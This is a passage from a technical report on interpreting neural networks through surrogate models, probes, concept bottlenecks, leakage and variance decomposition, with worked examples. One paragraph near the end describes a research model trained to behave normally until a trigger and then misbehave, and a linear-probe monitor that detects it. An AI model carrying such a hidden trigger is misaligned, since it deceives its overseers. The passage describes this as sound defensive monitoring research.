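Many classifiers already have an additive head, which multiplies each number in the last hidden layer by a weight and adds up the results. These numbers are hard to interpret because a single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated patterns. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) keeps the head linear but changes the features it adds up.

It does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a list of numbers from a dictionary of patterns while using as few patterns as possible at a time. If z is the list of hidden features, the autoencoder computes

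a = ReLU(Mz + b), and then ẑ = Mᵀa

where a says how strongly each dictionary pattern is active, ẑ is the rebuilt list, and the training adjusts M and b. The hope is that each entry of a responds to one recognisable pattern. Building the model takes four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the true outcomes.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild the network's last hidden layer.
3. Freeze the hidden layers and the autoencoder, and retrain only the head's weights W on the true outcomes, with ẑ in place of z.
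4. Multiply the two matrices. Since Wẑ = (WMᵀ)a, a single linear layer now leads from the dictionary features to the prediction.

To name a dictionary feature, Elhadri and colleagues group the training rows that activate it most strongly and run a program that looks for a short rule describing the group. On census data used to predict income, one feature got the rule "not married, education level below 13, capital gain of at most 8,028", which covers 76 per cent of the rows in its group. Another rule, for women of 18 or under who work at most 24 hours a week, covers only 24 per cent of its group. The program finds no rule for some features, but the model still uses them.

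The final layer therefore gives exact weights to features whose names are approximate. Several features can also have nearly the same name. Three in the census model have rules for unmarried people with little education, with age limits of 37, 34 and 31. Ranking the features one by one may make youth look less important than it is, because its effect is spread over several of them. A prediction uses about 29 active features on average on this dataset and about 115 on a dataset of forest types. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how readable the model is.

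XNNTab performed almost as well as the network it was built on, with a macro F1 within 0.01 of the network's on all seven datasets. Macro F1 averages performance over the classes and has a maximum of 1. XNNTab scored higher than logistic regression and decision trees on six of the datasets, but lower than boosted trees on six. The study did not include an EBM, so it's hard to say whether a network was needed for these tables.

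### Naming the features first

In concept bottleneck models, the features are named before training, so no one has to search for names afterwards. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resized one of a network's layers to have one unit per concept, such as "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray, and trained each unit to match people's labels for that concept. The head then predicts the outcome from the concept units alone. In this report's notation, φ(x) is the list of predicted concepts and h(φ(x)) is the predicted outcome.

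The concept network and the head can be trained sequentially, independently or jointly. In sequential training, the concept network is trained first and frozen, and the head then learns to predict the true outcomes from its predictions. In independent training, the head learns from human concept labels and receives predicted concepts only when the model is in use. Joint training updates both parts together to minimise the outcome error plus λ times the concept error, so the concept units can change in ways that help predict the outcome.

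On 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, the sequential and joint models graded arthritis with a typical error of 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. Both models did worse than the ordinary network on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, where the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour. The ordinary network got 17.5 per cent of birds wrong, the joint model 19.9 per cent and the sequential model 24.3 per cent.

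A head can be hard to interpret even when its inputs are named concepts. For bird classification, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer, so anyone can rank the attributes by their weights. For knee grading, they used a three-layer network, which combines the concepts in ways that can't be read from its weights. A radiologist can still test directly whether this head relies on a concept by changing the concept's value, for instance marking a bone spur as absent, and seeing what happens to the predicted grade.

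The design needs concept labels for the training data, which *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a 2023 survey, lists among its main limitations. Looking for the same concepts in an ordinary network might avoid that work, but it was less accurate when Koh and colleagues tried it. Their linear models, fitted to an ordinary network's hidden units, got 9.3 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3 per cent for the bottleneck models, and did clearly worse on the knee concepts too. An ordinary network may have no feature that corresponds well to a doctor's concept.

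Even in a bottleneck model, a unit can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) contrasts the standard design, which requires only that the concept be predictable from the unit, with a "minimal" design, which also requires that the unit be predictable from the concept. Without that second requirement, the "wing colour" unit could also carry information about the beak. The head could then give the unit a large weight for reasons that have little to do with wings.

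### EBMs on hand-designed image features

Another way to get readable features from an image is to write formulas for them. Schug, Yerramreddy and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Explainable Boosting Machines to Scientific Image Data*, did this for pictures of very cold clouds of atoms. A wave called a soliton shows up in such a cloud as a dark stripe, and the task was to sort stripes into three types, with 2,229 examples of one type, 796 of another and only 66 of the third, called vortices. A program fitted an adjustable wave-shaped filter to each picture and recorded the stripe's position and the strength of the filter's response in each quarter of the surrounding region. An EBM then learned the stripe types from these measurements, without any network.

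The EBM was right 84.8 per cent of the time. Its plots showed that pairs of quarters mattered jointly, so Schug and colleagues added ratios between quarters as new features, and accuracy rose to 88.0 per cent. With further measurements from a curve fitted to the cloud's density, it reached 92.8 per cent, compared with 91.9 per cent for the best neural network. But the best EBM found only 44.5 per cent of the vortices, the rare type, while the network found 96.6 per cent, although the network also raised more false alarms.

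In a follow-up, *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, Spielman and Zwolak (2026) used measurements from curves fitted to the upper and lower halves of the cloud, and the EBM did better. Its balanced accuracy, the average success rate over the three types, was 92.2 per cent, rising to 94.3 per cent when they added altered copies of the vortex pictures to the training data. The better of their two convolutional networks reached 87.0 per cent. They conclude that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. However, the comparison favours the EBM, because they did not tune the networks' settings and the stripe types came from a program that classifies stripes by the same kind of fitted-curve measurements. The EBM therefore received numbers very close to those that had determined the right answers, while the networks worked from pixels.

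The rankings, however, are easy to check against physics. In the follow-up, the depth and asymmetry of the stripe ranked high and one of its position measurements had an almost flat curve, as expected for types defined by shape. Spielman and Zwolak warn that an EBM's explanations are "only as meaningful as the tabular representation" it receives. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar model that uses three hand-designed features to spot storm clouds in satellite images. Weather scientists can inspect its curves and change them where they look wrong, which few people could do with the curve for a unit in a hidden layer.

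### Replacing a model or explaining it

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* treats the design of a transparent model as a separate problem from the explanation of an opaque one. The designs above fall on both sides of that line:

| Design | Frozen when the readable part is fitted | Readable part learns to predict | Ranking orders | Makes the predictions in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
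| Distilled additive model | whole network | network's outputs | raw columns | the network |
| EBM on brain-scan networks | eleven networks | diagnosis | whole brain and ten patches | the EBM |
| XNNTab | hidden layers and autoencoder | true outcomes | sparse features, some named | the new linear layer |
| Concept bottleneck | concept network, except in joint training | true outcomes | named concepts | the new head |
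| EBM on cold-atom images | measurement formulas | stripe type | measurements | the EBM |

When the readable model makes the predictions, its ranking describes the predictor people use, at least from the features onward. The EBM's contributions for an Alzheimer's patient are the ones that produced that patient's predicted risk. The whole-brain network might have weighed the same evidence differently, but that doesn't matter because nobody acts on its prediction alone. *Automation of Quantum Dot Measurement Analysis via Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) gives this as a reason to use EBMs on images, since they need no surrogate explanation.

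When the network stays in use, the readable model's feature ranking is a claim about another model, and it can be false. Suppose a hospital takes the deep features of its scan network and fits an EBM to the true outcomes. If it then replaces the network's head with the EBM, the EBM's importance chart describes how patients get their risk scores. If it keeps the head and prints the same chart next to the network's prediction, the chart describes a second predictor that uses the same features. The EBM was never fitted to the network's predictions, so even if it is very accurate, the head may use those features differently.

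Fitting the EBM to the network's predictions makes it match the network more closely, but the network still makes the decisions, so the ranking needs to be checked against it. Tan and colleagues did this by varying the credit column in the network itself.

Some models are only partly readable. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, train a model whose prediction is a sum of one curve per column and a transformer, a large neural network, that receives all the columns:

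β₀ + s₁(x₁) + … + sₚ(xₚ) + G(x₁, …, xₚ)

Everything is trained together, and terms are randomly switched off during training, which pushes each curve to predict the outcome by itself. The model matches a comparable transformer's accuracy, and the curves are part of the model. But G is unrestricted, so a column with a flat curve can still have a large effect on the prediction through G, and a ranking based on the curves alone can be wrong.

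### From the raw input to the feature

A second-stage model replaces h in h(φ(x)) and leaves φ unchanged. If φ is a deep network, most of the computation is still unexplained, even if the new head is easy to read. A doctor who sees "feature 17" ranked first on a chart knows which number matters most, but not what in the scan makes it rise. Hypothetically, feature 17 might rise with lesion size, or with the brightness setting of the scanner at the hospital that sees the sickest patients, and the EBM's curve for it could look the same in both cases.

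Kang and colleagues' patches limit where the evidence can come from, because each patch network can only use what is inside its cube. But if a patch near the hippocampus ranks high, for example, its rank still doesn't show whether the network responded to shrunken tissue or to a flaw in how the scan was processed.

A named feature may not measure what its name describes. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used interpretability methods to trace predicted concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. The bird labels used by Koh and colleagues suggest how this can happen. To remove noise, they gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so if most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled "black wings". A network can predict that label by recognising a crow from its beak, even in a photograph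 that hides the wings. Its concept accuracy would be excellent, and "wing colour" could top the ranking even if the network never used the wings.

When nobody can name the features, an explanation can show examples instead of ranking the features. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) take the activations from one layer of a trained network and predict each new case from the training cases with the most similar activations. The explanation is a short list of these training cases, which a person can look at. In their tests, this method could match the original network's accuracy, but its accuracy depended heavily on which layer they used. A doctor shown three earlier scans can judge whether they resemble the new one, but still has to guess which of their shared properties the network detected.

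## Does a model trained on a network's features show what the network uses?

If a second-stage model predicts a diagnosis well from a network's deep features, the features must contain information about the diagnosis. The network's own head may still use only part of that information, or none of it.

### Why hidden layers keep information the head ignores

The last hidden layer of an image network often holds hundreds of numbers, and for a yes/no outcome the usual head reduces them to one weighted sum. With 768 numbers, the layer can change in 767 independent directions without changing the sum. Information encoded along those directions doesn't affect the prediction, so ordinary training puts little pressure on the earlier layers to remove it.

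Some of this information is there before training starts. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, popularised the probe, a small classifier fitted to the numbers in one hidden layer while the network stays fixed. They tried probes on an untrained network for reading handwritten digits. The network's own output layer could do no better than chance, but the probes' error rate fell from 8 per cent near the input to 2 per cent further up, although the layers in between had random weights.

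Layers lose information mainly because they have too few outputs to hold all the variation in their inputs. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear formula could rebuild each layer's input from its output in nine trained image networks. The R² was close to 1 for layers with enough outputs, at any depth. In seven of the networks, it fell across the layers that combine neighbouring positions, to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last one. How much a layer had to compress its input predicted the loss more consistently than its depth did.

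A network's last layer can contain useful information about the right answer even when the network answers incorrectly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a language model had to pick the right item from about 50 candidates. When it picked a wrong one, a probe on its last layer still found the right item 74 per cent of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

### A feature that predicts well and does nothing

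A small example shows how this misleads someone who reads a second-stage model. Let y be the true severity of a disease, with mean 0 and variance 1. A network has two deep features, each equal to y plus independent noise:

z₁ = y + e₁, where e₁ has variance 1
z₂ = y + e₂, where e₂ has variance 0.25

The head outputs the first feature, so f = z₁. The network relies on z₁ for everything and on z₂ for nothing.

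An analyst now fits a linear model az₁ + bz₂ to the true severity. The features have variances 2 and 1.25, and their covariance with each other and with y is 1. The weights with the smallest squared error therefore solve

2a + b = 1
a + 1.25b = 1

which gives a = 1/6 and b = 4/6. The second-stage model ranks the unused feature first because it is the less noisy measurement of y. If the analyst fits the same model to the network's output instead, the right-hand sides become 2 and 1, the covariances of the features with z₁. The solution is then a = 1 and b = 0, which is the head itself.

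A third possibility is that the surrogate is never given z₁. For example, an analyst might keep only the features that correlate best with the outcome, which would select z₂ over z₁. A surrogate fitted to the network's output with z₂ alone gives it a weight of 0.8. The network doesn't use z₂, but z₂ helps predict its output because z₁ and z₂ both contain y.

| Model | Weight on z₁ | Weight on z₂ | R² against y | R² against the network |
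|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's head | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted to y | 1/6 | 4/6 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Fitted to the network | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted to the network, without z₁ | none | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

(The head scores 0 against y because it passes on all of the noise in z₁, which makes its squared error as large as that of always predicting the average.)

The model fitted to y is far more accurate than the network, so an accuracy check would only increase the analyst's confidence in it. But both models receive the same features, so such a large difference in accuracy means they must combine those features differently.

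A well-trained head will often have found the same predictive features as a surrogate fitted to the outcome. If the head is linear and was trained on the same features, patients and outcome, refitting it to the outcome should give something close to the original. A close match is less likely when the features come from an earlier layer, when the head was trained on another hospital's patients, or when training stopped early. It is also less likely when many features carry nearly the same information, because very different weights can then give almost equal accuracy, and the refit may settle on different ones.

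### What a probe can establish

A second-stage model fitted to true outcomes is a kind of probe, usually with curves in place of plain weights. Most of what language-model researchers have found about the limits of probes also applies to these models. In his review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes the main weakness as a disconnect between the network and the probe, because they are trained in separate steps and the second step does not involve the network's own task.

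A probe's good score may reflect its own ability to memorise rather than what the hidden layer contains. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which each word gets a random label and a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more flexible ones low selectivity, which is a reason to be cautious about an EBM with many pair terms.

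Even a selective probe can detect a property the network has no use for. Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained networks on data in which every example had the same value for a linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict this property, the equivalent of z₂ in these networks, from the hidden layers.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, followed such information all the way to the output. They showed pictures of simple objects to models that process both images and text, and put questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the scores for "yes" and "no" normally settle the answer. Linear probes then tried to recover the object's colour, one of eight, from different stages of the computation. For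 one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, they got these results:

| What the probe receives | Accuracy for the object's colour |
|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 |
| 30 to 40 highest logits | 0.84 |
| All variants of "yes" and "no" (about 10 to 13 logits) | 0.36 |
| Two logits, "yes" and "no" | 0.14 |
| Guessing | 0.12 |

The full list of scores retains nearly all the colour information in the hidden layers, but the two scores that determine the answer retain almost none of it. The full list also retains information about properties that weren't in the question, such as the object's size.

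The 0.14 does not show that the model ignored colour. The colour probes used only questions about objects that were in the picture, so the right answer was always yes. A model that checked the colour would answer yes whether the question was about a blue sphere or a red one, so its answer would not reveal the colour even though the model had used it. To find out what information the model used, someone has to change that information and see whether the answer changes.

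### Removing information from a hidden layer

The best-known removal method is amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. If h is the list of numbers in a hidden layer and w is the list of a linear probe's weights, the method replaces h with

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes whatever this probe was reading. A new probe may still find traces of the property, so the procedure trains another one, deletes again and repeats. The later layers then run on what remains. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model. Some properties that probes could read very well turned out to matter little for the model's predictions.

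Probes sometimes show what a model uses. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then used it to adjust a language model's hidden layers. This improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property, not whether it uses a particular feature. In the two-feature example, the first probe for y reads mostly z₂, and deleting its direction changes the network's output only slightly. A second probe can still predict y with an R² of 0.36. Deleting that direction as well leaves nothing, and the output becomes constant. This shows that the network uses information about y, but not which of the two features supplied it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that removal can accidentally damage other information,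 and that an unchanged output does not prove that the network did not use the property, because another part of the network may hold a copy.

Activation patching copies information from one input to another instead of deleting it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. The network keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the image, plus a summary list that it uses to make its prediction. They took the numbers for one shape in a two-shape picture and substituted them at the same position while the network processed a one-shape picture, then let the remaining layers run.

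In the middle layers, this copying could change the count from one to two, even though probes read the total poorly from those patches. In the final layers, probes read the total from the same patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying them changed nothing, apparently because the network had already moved the count into the summary. So a probe's accuracy does not show whether the network uses a feature. Similar patterns held across 20 pairs of pictures, though all in one small network with an artificial task.

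*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a second-stage model's ranking of features shows which ones the network uses. Tiwari and colleagues used a probe that detects whether a statement is true from one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B, while the model was under instructions to answer wrongly. A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind XNNTab, split the layer into 16,384 features. They ranked these features by how closely each one lined up with the probe's weights, and then by how much a small change in it would shift the model between "True" and "False". The top 100 features of the two rankings had 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, but the first ranking's top 100 still missed 88 of the second's. Over all the features, the rank correlation was 0.10.

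They then deleted groups of features and let the model finish. Deleting 16 features that ranked high in both rankings reversed the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, and deleting 54 reversed it on 27 per cent. Deleting features that ranked high only in the probe's ranking reversed 6 per cent, and deleting random ones reversed 1 per cent. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when they made the rankings on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Deleting shared features then reversed 12 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for probe-only features and 1 per cent for random ones. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but much less than their rank would suggest.

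Part of the mismatch came from looking at weights alone, because a feature can have a large weight but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contributions to the probe's output, deleting them reversed 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for the 16 with the best-aligned weights. An EBM's usual importance score averages contributions over the data, so it should avoid this error.

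The mismatch between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses is also larger in some models than in others. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four language models encode relations such as which category a thing belongs to, and whether changing the encoding changes the words they predict. Two Llama models scored fairly high on both. In Qwen3 14B, the relations were often easy to decode but had little influence on the model's predictions.

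### Concept scores that carry more than their concept

Leakage occurs when a unit in a concept bottleneck model carries information beyond its named concept. For example, a "wing colour" unit might also carry information about the beak. This can happen because a concept score is a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Scores of 0.93 and 0.97 both mean that a part is present, but the head can use the difference between them as a clue to something else. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. Training can push that information into the score for tumour grade. A ranking that puts "tumour grade" first would then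 correctly identify the score the head uses, but that score would also reflect whether the cancer has spread.

Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of leakage for one concept as

I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y)

where c is the true concept label, ĉ is the model's score for it, I is the mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another) and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. A positive value means that the score reveals more about the outcome than the concept itself does.

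Leakage can account for most of a model's accuracy. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six concept models on PartImageNet, a set of photographs with 40 labelled parts and 158 object classes. A classifier given the true part labels got the class right only about 12 per cent of the time, because so many classes share the same parts. Models that round every concept to present or absent reached 9 or 10 per cent. Models that pass on unrounded scores or richer representations reached 71 to 75 per cent, close to the 77 per cent of an ordinary network. All six identified the parts with 98 or 99 per cent accuracy, so the usual measures of concept accuracy would not have revealed the leak.

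The bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used have the same problem in a milder form. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that people had marked in each photograph. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5 per cent of the time, while concept models typically exceed 70 per cent. Saralajew and colleagues do not treat 37.5 per cent as a hard limit, because only one person labelled each photograph and some labels are wrong.

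To find the source of the extra accuracy, they restricted how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. A simple classifier using only the scores named the species correctly 72 per cent of the time when the scores could draw on the whole image, and 43 per cent when each came from a patch 33 pixels wide. With 9-pixel patches it managed 16 per cent, but concept accuracy also dropped, from 96 to 76 per cent, so part of that fall came from less accurate concept scores. When they also trained the 33-pixel model to name the species, the classifier's accuracy rose from 43 to 55 per cent, while concept accuracy fell from 90 to 71 per cent.

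Their audit also supports the earlier suspicion about giving every bird of a species the same labels. With such labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the area around the bird's head, the easiest part to recognise a species by.

In some designs, the head uses more than the displayed scores. A concept embedding model gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a score, and its head uses the lists. When Saralajew and colleagues trained one on the labels for individual photographs, it named 67.5 per cent of species, but a classifier using only the displayed scores could reproduce 52.2 per cent. In a version trained on species-level labels, blurring the relevant part of the bird changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases, although it lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034.

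Another test for leakage resembles a control task. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels contain no information about the image or the outcome. If the retrained model still predicts the outcome, the information must be arriving by some other route. But a low leakage score does not prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 on the measure above and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the outcome from the image without using its concepts.

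Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes that leakage is a fault, pointing out that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales can be accurate only if the missing information reaches it some other way. He argues that people can still correct such a model's concepts, provided that its training includes cases where all the concepts have been set to their true values. This is a reasonable defence of leaky models as predictors, but it does not justify taking their concept rankings at face value, since a concept's rank still reflects information that its name does not mention.

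### When the original head does not matter

A broader version of Espinosa Zarlenga's defence is that many people who build a second-stage model, including Kang and colleagues, want good predictions or new knowledge rather than a description of an old head. In the two-feature example, the hospital should switch to the model fitted to y, which cuts the squared error from 1 to 1/6. A researcher would also learn that z₂ is the better marker of the disease, and could then investigate what it measures in the scan.

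Barez and colleagues take a similar view. They recommend probes for finding out what a layer contains, checking whether it holds sensitive information, and suggesting hypotheses to test by intervention. Their best example is a monitor for a language model that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then to misbehave. A linear probe built from unrelated question-and-answer pairs separated the two states with an AUC above 0.99. Such a monitor works whether or not the model uses the direction that the probe reads.

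The same reasoning applies to a lender who finds that a second-stage model can predict applicants' race from a credit network's deep features. The lender has learned that the network's head could use race, but still doesn't know whether it does.

### What would support a claim about the network

To support a claim about the head, a surrogate should be trained on the head's own output, on the log-odds scale if the outcome is yes or no. The surrogate should also receive every feature that the head receives. In the last row of the table, where one feature is left out, the surrogate assigns importance to a feature the network never uses, and its fidelity of 0.40 is the only indication that something is wrong.

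Even then, the ranking is a hypothesis until someone changes the features inside the network. The most direct ablation replaces one patient's value of zⱼ with another patient's, keeps the other features fixed and runs the original head again. In the example, swapping z₂ between two patients leaves both predictions unchanged, while swapping z₁ exchanges them. Deleting a feature from the surrogate and refitting it is different, because the refitted model can use the remaining features to recover some of the lost fidelity. The surrogate refitted without z₁ still has 40 per cent of its fidelity, whereas the network without z₁ would give every patient the same prediction.

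Some features matter only when others are absent, like the two symptoms that could each keep an alarm on. The ablation therefore has to cover many patients, including some with only one of the two symptoms, and should sometimes change features together. Tiwari and colleagues' comparison with random features is also worth copying, because deleting enough of anything from a hidden layer will change the output.

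## What happens to interactions that an additive surrogate cannot represent?

An additive surrogate can rank features wrongly even when it receives every feature the head receives and is trained on the head's output, because it cannot represent interactions. It either omits an interaction or approximates it with the curve of a single feature, and both can change the ranking. A statistical decomposition shows how much an additive model misses and which features' importance it underestimates.

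### Main effects and total effects

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. It writes a function of p features as

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₚ(x₁, …, xₚ)

with one term for each feature, each pair, each triple and so on. If the features are independent of each other, the terms follow one after another:

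f₀ = E[f]
fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀
fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

Here E[f] is the average of f over the population, and E[f | xᵢ] is its average over the cases with a particular value of xᵢ. Each term contains whatever the simpler terms do not capture. If the features are independent, no two terms are correlated, so the variance of f is the sum of the variances of the terms.

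This makes it possible to give each feature a share of the variance. The main effect of a feature is the share due to its own curve:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

The total effect adds the shares of all the interactions that involve the feature:

Tᵢ = Sᵢ + Σ Sᵢⱼ + Σ Sᵢⱼₖ + …

These shares are also known as Sobol indices. With 20 features there are more than a million of them, and *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) notes that people rarely estimate any beyond pairs. The total effect Tᵢ, which Homma and Saltelli introduced, can be computed without estimating each interaction separately. It is half the mean squared change in f, divided by the variance of f, when xᵢ is replaced with a fresh value drawn from the population and the other features stay fixed. This is the swap test from the discussion of ablation, so the total effect measures how much a network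 relies on a feature.

The difference between a feature's total effect Tᵢ and its main effect Sᵢ measures its part in interactions. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that if the two are close, the feature hardly interacts with others, and if the total effect is near zero, one can fix the feature at a default value and lose almost nothing. A main effect near zero does not justify fixing the feature, because it may still matter through interactions.

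The main effects together account for the additive share, which is the fraction of the variance that the best additive model can reproduce. Interactions account for the rest.

### A surrogate that fits well and ranks wrongly

Take four independent features, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a network that computes

f = 3x₁ + x₂ + 1.5x₃x₄

Each of the three terms has mean zero, and their variances are 9, 1 and 2.25, which add up to 12.25. The best additive surrogate, 3x₁ + x₂, has an R² of 10/12.25, or 0.82.

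| Feature | Average contribution in the surrogate | Main effect | Total effect | Change in f when the feature flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 6 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 3 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 3 |

The surrogate ranks x₂ second and assigns no importance to x₃ or x₄, even though flipping x₃ always changes the network's output by 3 and flipping x₂ changes it by only 2. The direction of x₃'s effect depends on x₄. Raising x₃ from −1 to +1 adds 3 to the output when x₄ is +1 and subtracts 3 when x₄ is −1. Each case covers half the population, so the surrogate's single curve for x₃ is flat because it averages the two effects.

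More data would not help, because 3x₁ + x₂ is the best additive surrogate even when fitted to the whole population. Testing the surrogate itself by deleting x₃ would not help either, because the surrogate never used x₃ and its output would stay the same.

If an analyst fitted one surrogate to the cases with x₄ = +1 and another to the rest, x₃ would rank second in both, with opposite slopes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a related step, looking for regions of the data where a model is close to additive before reading its curves.

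The additive share limits how wrong the ranking can be, provided the features are independent. A feature's total effect cannot exceed its main effect by more than the share of all interactions, which is 1 minus the additive share. So if two features' main effects differ by more than that, their total effects must be in the same order. In the example, the limit is 0.18. The main effect of x₁ exceeds the next largest by 0.65, so x₁ is the most important feature, and an analyst could know this without finding the interaction. The order of the other three features remains uncertain. With an additive share of 0.98, only features within 0.02 of each other could change places, though in a long list of minor features that may be most of them.

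Some interactions are large enough for poor fidelity to give them away. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated an outcome equal to

3x₁ − 6x₂ + 12x₂·[x₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if x₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. They trained a random forest on 1,000 cases and drew the forest's average prediction against x₂. The line was almost flat, although x₂ has a slope of −6 in half of the cases and +6 in the other half. Without the noise, x₁ has a total effect of 0.2, and x₂ and x₃ have 0.8 each. An additive surrogate would rank x₁ first and the other two at zero, but its R² would be only 0.2, so nobody would be likely to trust it. The four-feature surrogate is more dangerous because 0.82 looks respectable.

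### AND and XOR

The functions AND and XOR show how much an additive model can lose on just two inputs. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. AND is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and XOR is 1 when exactly one is. A network can compute both with very few units, since AND is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and XOR is x₁ + x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

AND has a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 3/16. Its average is 1/2 when x₁ is 1 and 0 when x₁ is 0, so the curve for x₁ goes from −1/4 to +1/4 and has a variance of 1/16. The same is true of x₂. Together they account for 2/16 of the 3/16, so the additive share is two thirds. The best additive surrogate gives these predictions:

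| x₁, x₂ | AND | Additive surrogate | XOR | Additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

XOR gives the same result as the two-pixel edge detector: both curves are flat and the additive share is zero, even though each input has a total effect of 1. For AND, the surrogate is inaccurate but correctly ranks the two inputs as equally important. Interactions make a ranking wrong only when they account for a larger share of some features' effects than of others'.

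These figures also depend on the population. If each input is 1 in nine cases out of ten, the additive share of AND rises from 0.67 to 0.95 and that of XOR from zero to 0.78. If each input is 1 in one case out of ten, the share for AND falls to 0.18. A surrogate that fits a network well at one hospital may therefore fit it badly at another with a different mix of patients, even if the network is the same.

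Whether a model has interactions also depends on the scale of its output. Suppose two risk factors each add 3 to the log-odds of dying, starting from −6. The model is additive in the log-odds, but the risk of dying is 0.2 per cent with neither factor, 5 per cent with either one and 50 per cent with both, which is similar to an AND function. If each factor is present in half of the patients, the additive share of the risks is only 0.75. This is one reason to fit surrogates to the log-odds.

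On the log-odds scale, a head that is a single linear layer has no interactions between the features it receives, so an additive surrogate that uses those features can copy it exactly. The network still has interactions, but the earlier layers compute them and the features contain the results. Missing interactions are therefore mostly a problem for surrogates that use raw columns (as in Tan and colleagues' bike data), features from an earlier layer, or features that go into a head with hidden layers (as in Koh and colleagues' network for grading knees).

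### Why partial dependence gives the best additive summary

Partial dependence curves, which Tan and colleagues compared with their distilled ones, have the formula

PDⱼ(v) = E[f(v, X₋ⱼ)]

where v is the value given to feature j in every case and X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features, which keep the values they have in the data. An analyst might read off one such curve per feature, add the readings to the average prediction, and use the sum as a surrogate. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that with independent features no additive model can do better. The argument has three steps.

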